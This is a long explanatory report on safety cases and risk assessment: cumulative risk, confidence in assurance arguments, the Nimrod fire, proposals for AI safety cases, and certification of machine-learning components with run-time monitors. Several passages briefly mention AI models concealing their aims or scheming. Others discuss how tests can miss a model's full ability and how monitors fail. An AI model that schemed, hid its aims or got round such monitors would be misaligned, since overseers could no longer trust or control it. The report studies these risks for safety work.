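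Each company also took the other's decision as fixed. In practice, holding back may persuade a rival to wait or give a regulator time to act, while going ahead may make the rival hurry. A second product is also rarely an exact substitute for the first. It may add risk by being cheaper or easier to misuse.

Total risk can also grow through many small steps. Suppose a regulator allows any new product that adds no more than 10 per cent to the existing risk, and counts the risk from earlier products as existing risk. After ten products, the total could be 2.6 times its original level, and after 25 it could be nearly 11 times. Measuring every product against the risk on a fixed date would show the increase.

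Comparisons of risk per use can hide growth in total harm in the same way. If driverless cars caused 20 per cent fewer deaths per mile than human drivers, but people travelled twice as far in them, deaths would rise by 60 per cent. Whether a new system replaces an old one or adds to it therefore matters as much as how their risks per use compare.

When Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) judges whether an operator has met its duty to reduce risks as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), it considers only factors within that operator's control. Delaying work at one site might increase the danger at another, but ONR considers this separately, when it decides what action to take. An operator therefore cannot use other companies' risks to excuse its failure to take a reasonable precaution.

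A limit on total risk would deal with the problem more directly, but it has to cover everyone who contributes to that risk. HSE's limit of one accident killing 50 or more people in 5,000 years applies to a single major industrial activity, such as all the chemical units that one company runs at one location. Ten neighbouring companies could each stay just within the limit and together cause such an accident about once in 500 years. Only an authority responsible for the whole area could prevent this. If it could not estimate the probabilities, it could still limit something that inspectors can measure, such as the quantity of a dangerous chemical stored in the area.

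## Safety cases and how much confidence they justify

An operator that considers a risk acceptable usually has to convince a regulator too. In several industries it does this with a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. A safety case is useful for unquantifiable hazards because it can include claims that have no probability, but such claims also make it hard to judge how much confidence the argument deserves.

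### Why regulators asked for arguments

The British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, eight years after the Windscale reactor fire, as Habli, Hawkins and colleagues recount in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025). Railways and offshore oil companies followed after disasters in 1987 and 1988. Owners of high-rise housing began writing them after the Grenfell Tower fire killed 72 people in 2017.

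In the 1970s, a British committee on workplace safety explained why detailed rules had not been enough. Graydon and Holloway (2016) summarise its reasons in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*. Rules encouraged people to comply without thinking, so they missed other ways to reduce risk. Rules also took so long to make that many were out of date before or soon after they took effect.

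With a safety case, the regulator sets a goal, and the operator, which knows its own plant best, argues that it has met the goal. This suits new technology, for which there are few established rules, but it makes the regulator's job harder, because judging an argument takes more time and expertise than checking whether a machine has its guard.

NASA is moving the same way. Dezfuli, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Guidance on the Implementation of an Objectives-Driven, Risk-Informed, and Case-Assured Framework*, point out that nobody can objectively verify a mission's risk, because the true probability could be observed only over a great many identical missions. NASA policy therefore relies on an assurance case that grows as the project advances. "Assurance case" is a broader term for the same kind of argument as a safety case.

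### A small safety case

A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the vessel will not burst if it loses cooling". Evidence is the test results, records and analyses that are relevant to a claim. An argument is the reasoning that connects evidence to a claim, or one claim to another. The context sets out where the claims apply, and an assumption is something the writer takes as true without supporting it.

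The chemical vessel described earlier now has new shutdown software that has passed 4,600 simulated demands. The owner will accept no more than one burst in 1,000 years.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Main claim | The vessel will burst less than once in 1,000 years |
| Context | This plant, with its present chemical and operating temperature |
| Argument | The listed events cause few bursts, and nothing else causes many |
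| Cooling claim | Loss of cooling causes at most one burst in 200,000 years |
| Evidence | Cooling records, the simulated demands and valve tests |
| Overfilling claim | Overfilling causes at most one burst in 20,000 years |
| Evidence | Filling records and valve tests |
| Completeness claim | Everything else together causes less than one burst in about 1,060 years |
| Evidence | A hazard study and accident reports from similar plants |
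| Assumption | Maintenance crews never leave both protections switched off |

The owner can calculate the figures for cooling and overfilling, which together allow one burst in about 18,000 years. The figure in the completeness claim is what remains of the limit after subtracting these two. This allowance is generous, but nobody can defend a probability that the claim is true because, as with Hansson's unsinkable ship, there are too few similar analyses to estimate how often they are wrong.

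The owner's event tree implicitly depended on the same claim. In the safety case, the claim appears next to its evidence, where critics can challenge it.

### Looking for reasons to doubt

A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim, an inference or a piece of evidence. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) describes three types, shown here with examples from the vessel.

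| Type | Target | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | A claim or assumption | A log shows that a crew left both protections off for a day last year |
| Undermining | Evidence | The sensor on the test rig responds faster than the real one |
| Undercutting | The step from evidence to claim | Similar plants have had no other kind of burst, but they use a different chemical |

The maintenance log shows that the assumption is false, but that may not change the decision. If cooling fails once in ten years, the owner's limit is still met unless crews leave both protections off for more than about three and a half days a year, which an inspector can check.

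Some engineers build the whole safety case around doubts about its claims. In Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein's *Eliminative Induction*, confidence in a claim grows as people find and rule out reasons it might be false. Goodenough (2015), in *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument*, defines confidence as the absence of doubt. The software company BlackBerry QNX used this method for the 2018 certification of its operating system, after auditors had accepted its more conventional cases for years. The company reported that the method appeared to make the case more honest.

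Ruling out nine of ten doubts does not make a claim 90 per cent likely, because the remaining doubt may be the one that matters. The method also works only on doubts that somebody has thought of. Barrett and colleagues leave open whether answering a doubt should raise confidence above its original level or only return it to that level.

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed a stricter approach called Assurance 2.0. Assessors first check that each claim follows logically from the claims and evidence beneath it. They then search for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt the argument. While a defeater remains unresolved, every claim above it counts as unsupported, however good the rest of the case is. The developer can refute the defeater, change the system or the argument, or show that the remaining doubt poses a negligible risk. The aim is an "indefeasible" case, which *Quantifying Confidence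 in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) defines as one whose assessment no credible new information would change.

The Boeing test pilot's slow response to MCAS in 2012 was a defeater for the assumption that pilots would react quickly. Under Assurance 2.0, the claim that the aircraft was safe would have been unsupported until somebody addressed the defeater.

Bloomfield and Rushby also ask how well evidence distinguishes a true claim from a false one. Suppose, with invented figures, that a hazard study has a 90 per cent chance of finding nothing new if the vessel's list of hazards is complete and a 60 per cent chance if it is not. Finding nothing new multiplies the odds that the list is complete by only 1.5. Repeating the study by the same method would add even less, since it would probably miss the same hazards.

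Developers can also dismiss a defeater too easily. *Defeater Cards* (2026) recommends recording the reason for each dismissal and the assumptions behind it, so that reviewers can reconsider the dismissal if circumstances change.

### Calculating confidence

Many researchers have tried to work out a single figure for confidence in the main claim. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) proposed multiplying together the confidence in every claim that rests directly on evidence, which is valid if the claims are independent. A more cautious method adds up the doubts about each claim and subtracts the total from 100 per cent. This gives a minimum level of confidence, and is valid even if the claims are not independent. With ten claims at 99 per cent each, multiplication gives 90.4 per cent and the cautious method gives a minimum of 90 per cent. With 100 such claims, the figures are 37 per cent and zero.

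Under either method, adding a claim can only lower the calculated confidence. The vessel's owner could therefore raise it by deleting the completeness claim, even though this would make the safety case worse.

Graydon and Holloway examined 12 more elaborate methods. Five used Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how probabilities depend on one another. Six used theories that distinguish disbelief from lack of knowledge, and one used weighted averages. Graydon and Holloway altered the inventors' own examples to look for implausible results, and found some for nine of the methods. They had no suitable example to alter for the other three.

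In one test, a safety case covered 21 hazards, and the method rated support for the main claim at 0.801 out of 1. Graydon and Holloway then made the evidence for one hazard almost worthless, and the rating fell only to 0.765. When they described 19 of the other hazards as a single hazard, without changing the system or the evidence, the rating fell to 0.079.

In another method, the completeness of the hazard list barely affected the result. Cutting confidence in the list from 99.9 to 0.1 per cent lowered confidence in the system's safety only from 90.0 to 86.4 per cent. A third method scored a questionnaire about the people who compiled the list. Two incompetent engineers could score very highly by checking each other's work and keeping records of their attendance and competence.

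Graydon and Holloway found little evidence that any of the methods was accurate. One team tested its method on 31 students, but apparently used the same answers to tune the method and to judge it. Another surveyed 21 safety experts, and 13 agreed that its method would make assessments more accurate, but the survey did not test whether it did. Graydon and Holloway concluded that nobody should rely on such methods to decide whether to deploy a critical system until stronger research supports them.

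Many practitioners have similar doubts. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 practitioners, of whom 13 viewed numerical methods negatively and only one viewed them positively.

### Confidence in a cyber-misuse case

Barrett and colleagues tried the Assurance 2.0 calculations on a published template for arguing that an AI model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. The template uses an inability argument, in which the developer argues that a model cannot cause a particular harm. Here the developer has to show that the model would not help attackers with conventional attacks, even without safeguards, and that it poses no risk of new kinds of attack.

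Nobody can test a model on a kind of attack that does not yet exist. Barrett and colleagues therefore expanded this part into a hypothetical argument about limiting the damage. The developer would detect a new attack within one day, revise the safety case within the next five and take the model offline within one more. The damage in those seven days would stay below $1 billion, because no earlier attack of a new kind had cost more than that in the week after its detection.

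The three steps add up to exactly seven days, so any delay between them makes the seven-day claim false. Barrett and colleagues list another defeater, which is that staff might not follow the emergency procedure under pressure. The steps may also depend on the same staff and budget, in which case they are not independent.

The seven-day claim depends on seven separate judgements. Each was given an illustrative confidence figure, such as 60 per cent for detecting the attack in time. Multiplying these figures gave 20 per cent confidence in the claim, while adding up the doubts about each judgement gave zero. To reach 95 per cent by either method, the developer would need about 99.3 per cent confidence in each judgement. The claim is only a fragment of the full case, which would need higher figures.

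The developer relies on monitoring because nobody can predict new attacks, but doubts about the monitoring make it necessary to assess the risk of those same attacks. Barrett and colleagues suggest emphasizing resilience more, so that less depends on predicting attacks.

They proposed using a panel of language models instead of human experts to supply the probabilities. This makes the estimates easier to reproduce, which helps outsiders check them but does not make them accurate. Graydon and Holloway point out that a method that always reported medium confidence, whatever the evidence, would be perfectly repeatable.

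Barrett and colleagues concluded that credible figures are very hard to obtain, especially for catastrophic harms, but that trying to produce them can improve a safety case by showing which doubts matter most. They recommend asking outsiders to attack the case, and first investigating the defeaters that are most likely to be correct, most damaging to the argument and easiest to settle.

### What the developers of Assurance 2.0 now recommend

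In December 2025 Bloomfield and Rushby stopped recommending either calculation for general use. They found that the calculated confidence in the main claim was always very low and hardly depended on how the argument was built. The 99.3 per cent requirement is therefore partly a product of the formulas. Barrett and colleagues had suggested that several different arguments for the same claim might lower it.

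The replacement method considers why an argument needs each claim. If two claims cover separate parts of a problem, confidence in the whole can be an average of the confidence in each. If they address the same concern in different ways, as testing and automated code analysis can, confidence in the whole can be higher than in either claim alone.

Bloomfield and Rushby reply to Graydon and Holloway that they calculate confidence only after assessors have judged the argument sound. Assessors would reject a case with one nearly worthless piece of evidence before that calculation. In the hazard list example, their method gives 89.9 per cent confidence in safety if confidence in the list is 99.9 per cent, and 76.5 per cent if it is 85 per cent.

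This answer works for evidence that is plainly bad. It helps less with the vessel's completeness claim, which assessors must accept as true before the calculation begins, without a defensible number. Avoiding known counterexamples is also a modest test. Graydon and Holloway wanted researchers to check whether different analysts reach similar figures for the same argument, whether different acceptable arguments for one system give similar figures, and whether systems assigned low confidence have more accidents.

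Bloomfield and Rushby also describe a way to include the chance that the argument is wrong. If p is the probability that it is right, then:

total risk = p × risk if the argument is right + (1 − p) × risk if it is wrong

Suppose the vessel bursts once in 18,000 years if the argument is right and once in 200 if it is wrong. With 95 per cent confidence in the argument, the overall risk is about one burst in 3,300 years. Most of that risk comes from the chance that the argument is wrong, as it did for Hansson's ship. To meet the limit of one burst in 1,000 years, the owner needs about 81 per cent confidence. That figure depends on the burst rate if the argument is wrong, which is usually the number known least well.

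*Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) divides confidence into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, and tracks how a change in one assumption affects the main claim. An analyst can use this to find the assumptions that most need checking, even if the final confidence figure is unreliable.

### How the Nimrod safety case missed a fire hazard

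On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. Escaped fuel had ignited on an exposed part of a duct. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a Ministry of Defence team had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), a report for the government, the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave examined how the safety case had failed.

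The Nimrod safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. It was full of errors and missed the key dangers. Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. In another passage, quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, he called the work essentially a "tick-box" exercise.

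The people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe, which is what the safety case was supposed to show. They treated thirty years of flying as a reason to stop looking for fire risks, although that record could not rule out a rare fire. Anyone who examined the aircraft for ways it could burn could have found the dangerous arrangement of fuel and duct.

Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. The ministry accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases.

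The Nimrod safety case failed despite naming an independent adviser, so what outside reviewers look for matters as much as their independence. Barrett and colleagues compare a good review to a trial, in which the prosecution looks for weaknesses in the defence's argument. They cite an external review of a missile defence system in which the reviewers discovered a risk of accidental launch. One person involved attributed the discovery to the reviewers' lack of a strong bias towards confirming that the system was safe.

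### Whether safety cases prevent accidents

Haddon-Cave's conclusion applies to one aircraft, and nobody has shown that safety cases reduce accidents in general. Habli and colleagues, who favour safety cases, report critics' objection that robust evidence is lacking, and accept that industries adopt them because the idea seems sensible, without conclusive evidence that it works.

Better evidence would be hard to collect because serious accidents are rare and, as Graydon and Holloway note, companies generally keep their safety arguments confidential. Several industries adopted safety cases after disasters, when managers and regulators were changing other things too, so a later fall in accidents could have come from any of those changes.

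Engineers describe more modest benefits. Writing a safety case can expose a missing test or an unstated assumption, and later engineers can use the finished document to learn why a safeguard exists before they remove it. These are plausible reasons to write one, but they do not show that a system with a safety case is safer than one that meets a strict set of rules.

### Proposals for AI

Inability arguments appeal to AI developers because, if a model cannot help with a cyberattack, the developer does not have to estimate how many criminals would try to use it. However, the argument depends on the quality of its tests, because a model may fail a test that is harder than the real task or that does not bring out its full ability. The argument also no longer applies once a successor model gains the ability. The developer must then argue that safeguards would control the new model, or that it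 can be trusted not to misuse its abilities.

Habli and colleagues think that this work concentrates too much on models in isolation. Their BIG argument, which stands for "balanced, integrated and grounded", joins four parts:

- an ethical argument that weighs safety against values such as privacy and fairness;
- an argument about the whole system, including human oversight and backup measures;
- an argument about any model trained for one specific purpose;
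- an argument about any general-purpose model, including its dangerous capabilities.

They give the example of a model that recommends treatment for sepsis. It might suggest a drug that raises blood pressure for a patient whose pressure is already high. Clinicians have to recognise this danger before engineers can train the model to avoid it, so neither group can make its part of the argument alone. An inability case about weapons would not cover this kind of harm.

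The breadth of the BIG argument also makes it difficult to apply in practice. A hospital can describe its patients and staff but cannot inspect how a general-purpose model was made, and the model's developer cannot describe every hospital that will use it. Each would have to rely on the other to support some of its claims.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, argue that people writing about AI safety cases have misread safety engineering. Safety engineers begin a safety case during design and keep revising it until the system is retired. Many proposals for AI focus on the decision to release a finished model, which in effect means arguing that the model is safe because testers found nothing wrong. Feakins and colleagues compare this with aviation, where engineers rely on careful decisions throughout development and do not call an aircraft safe merely because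 it survived its test flights.

They fear that AI safety cases could become "paper safety", documents that only confirm what a company already believes, as happened with the Nimrod aircraft. They also object to two parts of an influential AI proposal. The first would turn successful arguments into fixed standards, although regulators introduced safety cases partly to escape fixed rules. The second would have reviewers consider "risk cases", which argue that a system is dangerous, alongside safety cases. British defence authorities had already considered and rejected this idea.

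Their own outline starts from the claim that an AI system will not lead to a catastrophe. It covers two hazardous events, a model helping with weapons of mass destruction and a model concealing its aims, and lists controls for each during development, deployment and later use. A full version would also need an argument that no other event could cause a catastrophe, which is the vessel's completeness claim on a much larger scale.

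One reply is that AI differs too much from older technology for the traditional methods to apply unchanged. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, argue that traditional cases depend on stable designs, precise specifications and known ways of failing. Developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it, and a company that builds a product on someone else's model may not be told when the model changes. Lee and colleagues propose templates for AI that include comparison with an existing system and continuous updating.

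This is a good reason to test finished models, since nobody can determine a model's abilities from its design, but it does not justify leaving development out of the case. Choices about training data and safeguards affect what a model does, and a developer can record its reasons as it makes them. The developer still has to test the model to find out whether those choices worked. For example, Feakins and colleagues cite a training method that, in tests, cut scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims, from over 10 per cent to under 1 per cent.

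Feakins and colleagues also argue that authors writing about AI justify safety cases by their success in other industries, and lose that justification if they do not use the same methods. This is true, but that success is poorly documented, as Habli, one of those colleagues, had acknowledged in a paper co-written a year earlier. An AI developer that copied the older methods faithfully would gain a well-tried way to find gaps in its reasoning, but no proof that the methods prevent accidents.

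## Machine learning components in vehicles, aircraft and plants

Many learned models are components of larger machines. A car may use one to find pedestrians in camera images, while conventional electronics apply the brakes. Engineers have well-tried standards for the brakes, but those standards rely on a complete specification, among other things that a learned component lacks.

### A specification made of examples

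Nobody can write a rule for which patterns of pixels are a pedestrian, so developers collect images, label the pedestrians in them, and let a computer adjust the model's numerical weights until its answers match the labels. The National Academies treat this data as the component's specification and point out that it is always incomplete. One high-definition colour image consists of about 6.2 million numbers, so even a huge collection covers a tiny part of what the camera might record. Developers have to assume that the answer for an input between training examples will lie between the answers for those examples, which is hard to ensure for some kinds of model.

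Training data can also lead a system to learn a rule that nobody intended. One system for distinguishing bears from dogs turned out to rely on snow in the background. A reviewer would have removed this rule from a written specification, but it was never written down.

Machine learning also makes the usual software checks much less useful, including the requirements tracing and structural coverage that DO-178C requires for airliners. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that people cannot interpret a neural network's weights, so there is little to trace. Every input also exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test can achieve 100 per cent coverage.

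### What 99.9 per cent accuracy means on the road

If a pedestrian detector gives the right answer on 99.9 per cent of its test images and every image contains a pedestrian, it misses one pedestrian in 1,000. If only one image in 100 contains a pedestrian, a detector with the same score could miss one in ten.

All the figures in this example are invented. The car's camera takes ten images a second, or 36,000 an hour. A single miss does little harm if the detector finds the person a tenth of a second later, so we assume that an accident requires ten misses in a row. We also assume that somebody steps into the car's path once in 100 hours of driving.

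| How the errors fall | Result |
|---|---|
| Every wrong image counts as a failure | 36 failures an hour |
| Ten misses in a row, each independent of the last | Practically never |
| A person missed once is missed throughout | One accident in 100,000 hours |
| The same, with most misses at night | One accident in 4,000 hours |

In the last row, 1 per cent of the test images show people at night, and the detector misses 5 per cent of those and 0.05 per cent of the rest. The overall accuracy is still 99.9 per cent. But if half of the people who step in front of the car do so at night, the detector misses about one in 40 people overall.

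The test score is compatible with every row of the table, so it cannot serve as a failure rate per hour. The second row is the least realistic, because consecutive images are nearly identical and whatever hides a person in one will probably hide them in the next. The last row reflects a tendency of machine learning described by the National Academies. Training tends to give up accuracy on rare cases to gain it on common ones, so errors increase when the rare cases become more common.

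More test images help only if they differ enough from one another. By the arithmetic used for reactor shutdown systems, about 4,600 correct answers in a row would support a claim that the miss rate is below one in 1,000. At ten images a second, a car could record that many in eight minutes on one street, but they would show very little about the miss rate on other streets.

The National Academies compare an image classifier that is right 97.0 per cent of the time with a common safety requirement of one error in a billion, and conclude that existing learning methods cannot close the gap on their own. The comparison is loose because the classifier's error rate is per image, while such requirements are usually per hour. The conclusion still holds for the invented car, since even one accident in 100,000 hours is 10,000 times the limit of one in a billion.

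### Tracing hazards to data

Researchers at the University of York developed a method called AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems). *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) explains its six stages using a road sign detector as an example. The details in the table's last column are invented.

| Stage | Question | Example for a stop sign |
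|---|---|---|
| Scope | How could the component contribute to harm? | The car misses the sign and enters a junction at speed |
| Requirements | What must the model do to prevent this? | Find the sign from 60 metres away, including in rain and at dusk |
| Data | Do the images reflect those requirements? | Faded, tilted and partly hidden signs in each kind of weather |
| Learning | Does the training method suit the task? | Reasons for choosing this model and its settings |
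| Verification | Does the model work on images it has not seen? | Separate results for rain and dusk |
| Deployment | Does it still work in the car? | Trials with the real camera and brakes |

Developers do this work alongside ordinary development and build a safety case from the results. If the model fails in rain during verification, they may go back and tighten the requirement, then collect more rainy images.

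The first stage matters because a correct output can be dangerous in the wrong setting. A car on a motorway might correctly recognise a sign meant only for vehicles leaving at the next exit and stop in the main carriageway. Paterson and colleagues therefore hold that nobody can claim a model is safe without considering its role, the vehicle and the vehicle's surroundings.

AMLAS makes it easier to see why a developer collected particular images, but it does not show that rain, dusk and leaves are the only conditions that matter. People draw up that list, and the safety case needs a claim that it is complete, like the one for the chemical vessel. The method was designed mainly for models trained on labelled data before release, and the paper does not cover large language models.

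### Searching for situations nobody has listed

ISO 21448, a 2022 standard for road vehicles, deals with harm from a system that works as designed but is not good enough for the situation. It sorts driving situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. The developer tries to shrink both hazardous groups by changing the design or limiting its use to address known hazards, and by looking for unknown ones through analysis, simulation and driving. For example, if engineers find in a test drive that the camera misses cyclists when the sun is low and the road is wet, they can redesign the system or limit its use in those conditions.

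A developer can estimate how often a fleet will encounter new kinds of hazardous situation without knowing what they will be. If the fleet has driven T hours and encountered n kinds exactly once each, it will encounter new kinds at a rate of about n/T. For example, a fleet that has driven 100,000 hours and encountered ten kinds exactly once each would encounter a new kind about every 10,000 hours. The fleet could easily have missed the kinds it encountered only once, so there are probably others like them that it did miss. The statistician I. J. Good published this rule in 1953 and credited Alan Turing with the idea.

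The rule estimates how often new kinds of hazard will appear, but not how severe they will be. It also assumes that the roads stay the same and that somebody recognises each hazard when it occurs. Even if only one kind of hazard had appeared exactly once, the fleet would need to drive for a billion hours before the estimate fell to one new kind per billion hours. ISO 21448 gives developers a good reason to search for unknown hazards, but the search has the same limit as any other test.

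### Limiting where the system works

A developer who cannot find every hazardous situation can still keep the system out of some of them by limiting its operating domain, the set of conditions under which it is designed and permitted to work. The National Academies give the example of a driving system for motorways in daylight and good weather. Such a car must detect when it is leaving its domain, perhaps by using satellite positioning to identify the road and a camera to check for poor light and fog.

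Suppose that 1 per cent of driving hours are foggy, and that the pedestrian detector causes an accident once in ten hours of fog. A car that drives in all conditions would have one fog accident in 1,000 hours. If the car recognises 95 per cent of the fog and refuses to drive in it, the rate falls to one in 20,000. This calculation assumes that unrecognised fog is no worse than other fog. The fog the car misses may be milder, or it may be dense fog at night that the camera mistakes for ordinary darkness.

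In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, notes that checking the limits of a domain can be fairly simple when a model has few inputs, but is much harder for images. New things can also appear inside the domain. A model learns only the features it needs for its training task, so it may not detect that an object is new if what sets it apart never varied in the training data. For instance, if everyone in the training images stood upright, the model might classify a person lying in the road as debris without flagging anything unusual.

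### Moving the safety claim to a monitor

Another approach is to accept that the learned component will sometimes be wrong and add a simple monitor, as Rushby suggested for aircraft software. When the monitor detects danger, it hands control to a conventional backup. Engineers call this run-time assurance. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) assesses it along with other techniques and recommends new standards specific to AI.

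Take a car whose learned driving system chooses its speed. A radar measures the distance to whatever is ahead, and the monitor applies the brakes if the car is about to run out of room to stop. At v metres a second, with a delay of t seconds and braking at a metres per second squared, the stopping distance is:

vt + v²/2a

At 20 metres per second, with a half-second delay and braking at 5 metres per second squared, the car needs 10 + 40 = 50 metres to stop. It moves 2 metres between checks and the radar may be wrong by 3 metres, so the monitor should act at 55 metres. The monitor has to detect the last moment at which the backup can still succeed, well before the danger would be obvious to a passenger. It should also act if the driving system stops sending commands or the radar stops working.

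With the monitor, the safety case rests mainly on the claim that whenever something solid comes within 55 metres, the monitor brakes and the car stops. Engineers know how to check this claim because it depends on physics, a short program and the failure rates of radar and brakes. Without the monitor, the safety case would have to show that the learned system always chooses a safe speed, which nobody can verify. The claim about the monitor holds however the learned system works internally, provided that the learned system cannot override the monitor.

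Its quality still affects the result:

accidents per hour = unsafe commands per hour × chance that the monitor or backup fails when needed

If the learned system gives an unsafe command once in 100 hours and the protection fails on one demand in 10,000, there will be one accident in a million hours. Testing can show that the protection is this reliable, as it can for a reactor's shutdown system. With the same protection, a rate of one accident in a billion hours would require the learned system to give an unsafe command no more than once in 100,000 hours.

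### Where the monitor fails

The stopping calculation assumes a dry road. On a wet road, braking might slow the car by only 3 metres per second squared, and the car would need 77 metres to stop. If the monitor triggered braking only at 55 metres, the car would hit the obstacle at about 11 metres per second, even if the monitor's code were correct. The monitor therefore has an operating domain too, and somebody has to check that the car stays inside it.

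The monitor also needs a source of information that does not share the learned component's weaknesses. If it uses the same camera as the detector, it may miss the same people. Radar can measure the distance to a lorry without identifying it, but a person reflects radar much more weakly. A monitor that had to determine whether an image contained a pedestrian would be another pedestrian detector, with no simple specification of its own. The design works best when the monitor can check a physical quantity, such as distance, height or temperature.

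Shared causes of failure limit how low the failure rate can go. If heavy rain disables both sensors in one of every 1,000 cases when the learned system gives an unsafe command, the protection will fail on at least one in 1,000 demands, however well engineers verify its software.

Needless interventions are dangerous as well. A monitor that checks ten times a second, with a one in a million chance of a false alarm per check, would brake the car needlessly about once every 28 hours of driving, perhaps with another car close behind. Developers then have a motive to make the monitor less sensitive or turn it off.

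An Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. American accident investigators found that the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian. Uber had set the manufacturer's emergency braking to switch off while its own system was driving. It had also programmed its system to delay hard braking by one second, to reduce false alarms. The remaining backup was a human operator, who was looking at a phone. The woman was walking into the car's path from the side, so even a monitor that did not need to classify her would have had to predict where she was going.

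Some machines cannot quickly reach a safe state. A car can usually stop, but an aircraft has to keep flying, so its backup must be able to fly it.

### What the National Academies found

The National Academies report, which describes the state of knowledge at the end of 2024, presents five findings. The first is that machine learning researchers and safety engineers need to reconcile their different methods, standards and cultures. The second is that machine learning systems now match or exceed people at many tasks, but using them in physical systems brings risks such as classification errors and malicious attacks. On one standard test with deliberately altered images, the best models were right little more than 70 per cent of the time.

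According to the third finding, current learned components do not meet safety-critical standards because their statistical assumptions discount rare events. The committee wants components that keep a verified level of accuracy throughout their operating domain. In the last two findings, it calls for a new engineering discipline that combines machine learning and safety engineering, and for new standards, regulations and tests.

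The third finding is demanding because, according to the same report, learned components will never be perfect and their specifications will always have gaps. The committee's more practical suggestion is that a component should estimate its own uncertainty for each input. A car that cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead could then slow down to get a better view. But the estimate must be reliable in unfamiliar conditions, and the committee concedes that nobody can fully check the assumptions behind novelty detection before the system is in use.

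### Rules for aircraft

EASA, the European aviation regulator, has started with general guidance that asks for "learning assurance", planned work to find and correct errors in the data and training as well as in the finished code. In 2024 it said it would at first accept learned components only if they contained no software at levels A or B, the two most critical.

The concept paper treats a monitor with a conventional backup as a way to compensate for incomplete evidence about how a model learned or how it produces its outputs. The monitor cannot replace a proper safety assessment, and the paper does not yet allow a lower assurance level for parts inside the learned component. Britain's military aviation regulator is more open to using system design in this way. Its notice (MAA, 2025) recommends that early models stay fixed and work within a defined domain, and says that design choices can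 make them less critical.

EASA also treats learned components differently from ordinary software, to which aviation assigns no failure rate. Where a safety assessment needs numbers, the agency wants applicants to use a learned component's measured performance to estimate cautiously how often it will fail in each way. This is more candid than leaving the component out of the calculation, but an applicant would be wrong to convert accuracy per image directly into failures per hour.

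Binding rules are still some time away. EASA proposed general standards in November 2025, and comments closed in March 2026. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, the agency had not yet responded to the comments in September, and a second proposal for particular areas of aviation was to follow. EASA (2026) released a draft update of the concept paper for comment in June. The draft extends the guidance to systems that learn by trial and error and to operations with no human user present.

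American regulators have begun with individual products. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe a neural network from Collins Aerospace, Cofer's employer, that recommends a cruising altitude to pilots. The company chose a function at level D because the pilot can ignore bad advice. The FAA agreed on the evidence needed for that case, and its first approvals will be for models that do not change once in service. The FAA's *Technical Discipline* page states that assurance for such systems cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance.

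A joint aviation standard from SAE International and EUROCAE is meant to bring the two approaches together. Their *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) describes a draft that covers only models at level C or below that are trained on labelled data before deployment. The first ballot drew about 1,800 comments. Publication was due in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists the standard as a draft, with a target date of 31 December.

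Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA is concerned that the draft emphasizes the development process over evaluation of the finished model. The agency wants evidence about the model, including its expected error and how much its output changes when an input changes slightly. Evidence about the process and evidence about the model both seem necessary, because a careful process can still produce a model that relies on snow to recognize bears, and a test of the finished model will reveal this only if it includes bears without snow.

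### Nuclear plants

Nuclear regulators have been similarly cautious. In September 2024 the Canadian, British and American regulators jointly published non-binding principles for AI in nuclear applications. The regulators advise companies to consider how serious an AI failure would be and how much the AI can do without human control, and to design the surrounding system so that it stays safe if the AI fails.

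A learned component is also less useful in a reactor's protection system. Engineers can specify the temperature and pressure at which the reactor must shut down, and a simple circuit can compare the readings with those limits. A learned model would make the safety argument harder. Learned models are more useful for searching maintenance records or spotting a worn pump early. Mistakes there can still affect safety, for example if a plant cancels inspections because a model wrongly classifies the pump as healthy.

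### Whether to keep learned components out of critical functions

Some engineers think the technology inside a component should make no difference. One quoted in Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future* would verify each feature by its behaviour and its effect on system safety, whether or not it uses a neural network. Excluding learned components could also mean losing safety improvements. EASA (2026), in a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, observes that some uses of AI could improve safety in ways that conventional methods cannot.

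The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants the workings of AI systems to be open to scrutiny. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* reports that the association regards "black box" systems, whose processing nobody can understand or track, as unsuitable.

Judging a system by its behaviour is reasonable for an altitude adviser, whose mistakes do little harm and happen often enough to count. It is much less convincing for a function that must fail less than once in a billion hours, because nobody can observe it for long enough. Regulators have the same problem with conventional software and deal with it by examining requirements and code, which is difficult with a learned model. The pilots' position is therefore stronger for the most critical functions, but weaker if it means relying on a person to catch every mistake, as the operator in Tempe was supposed to do.

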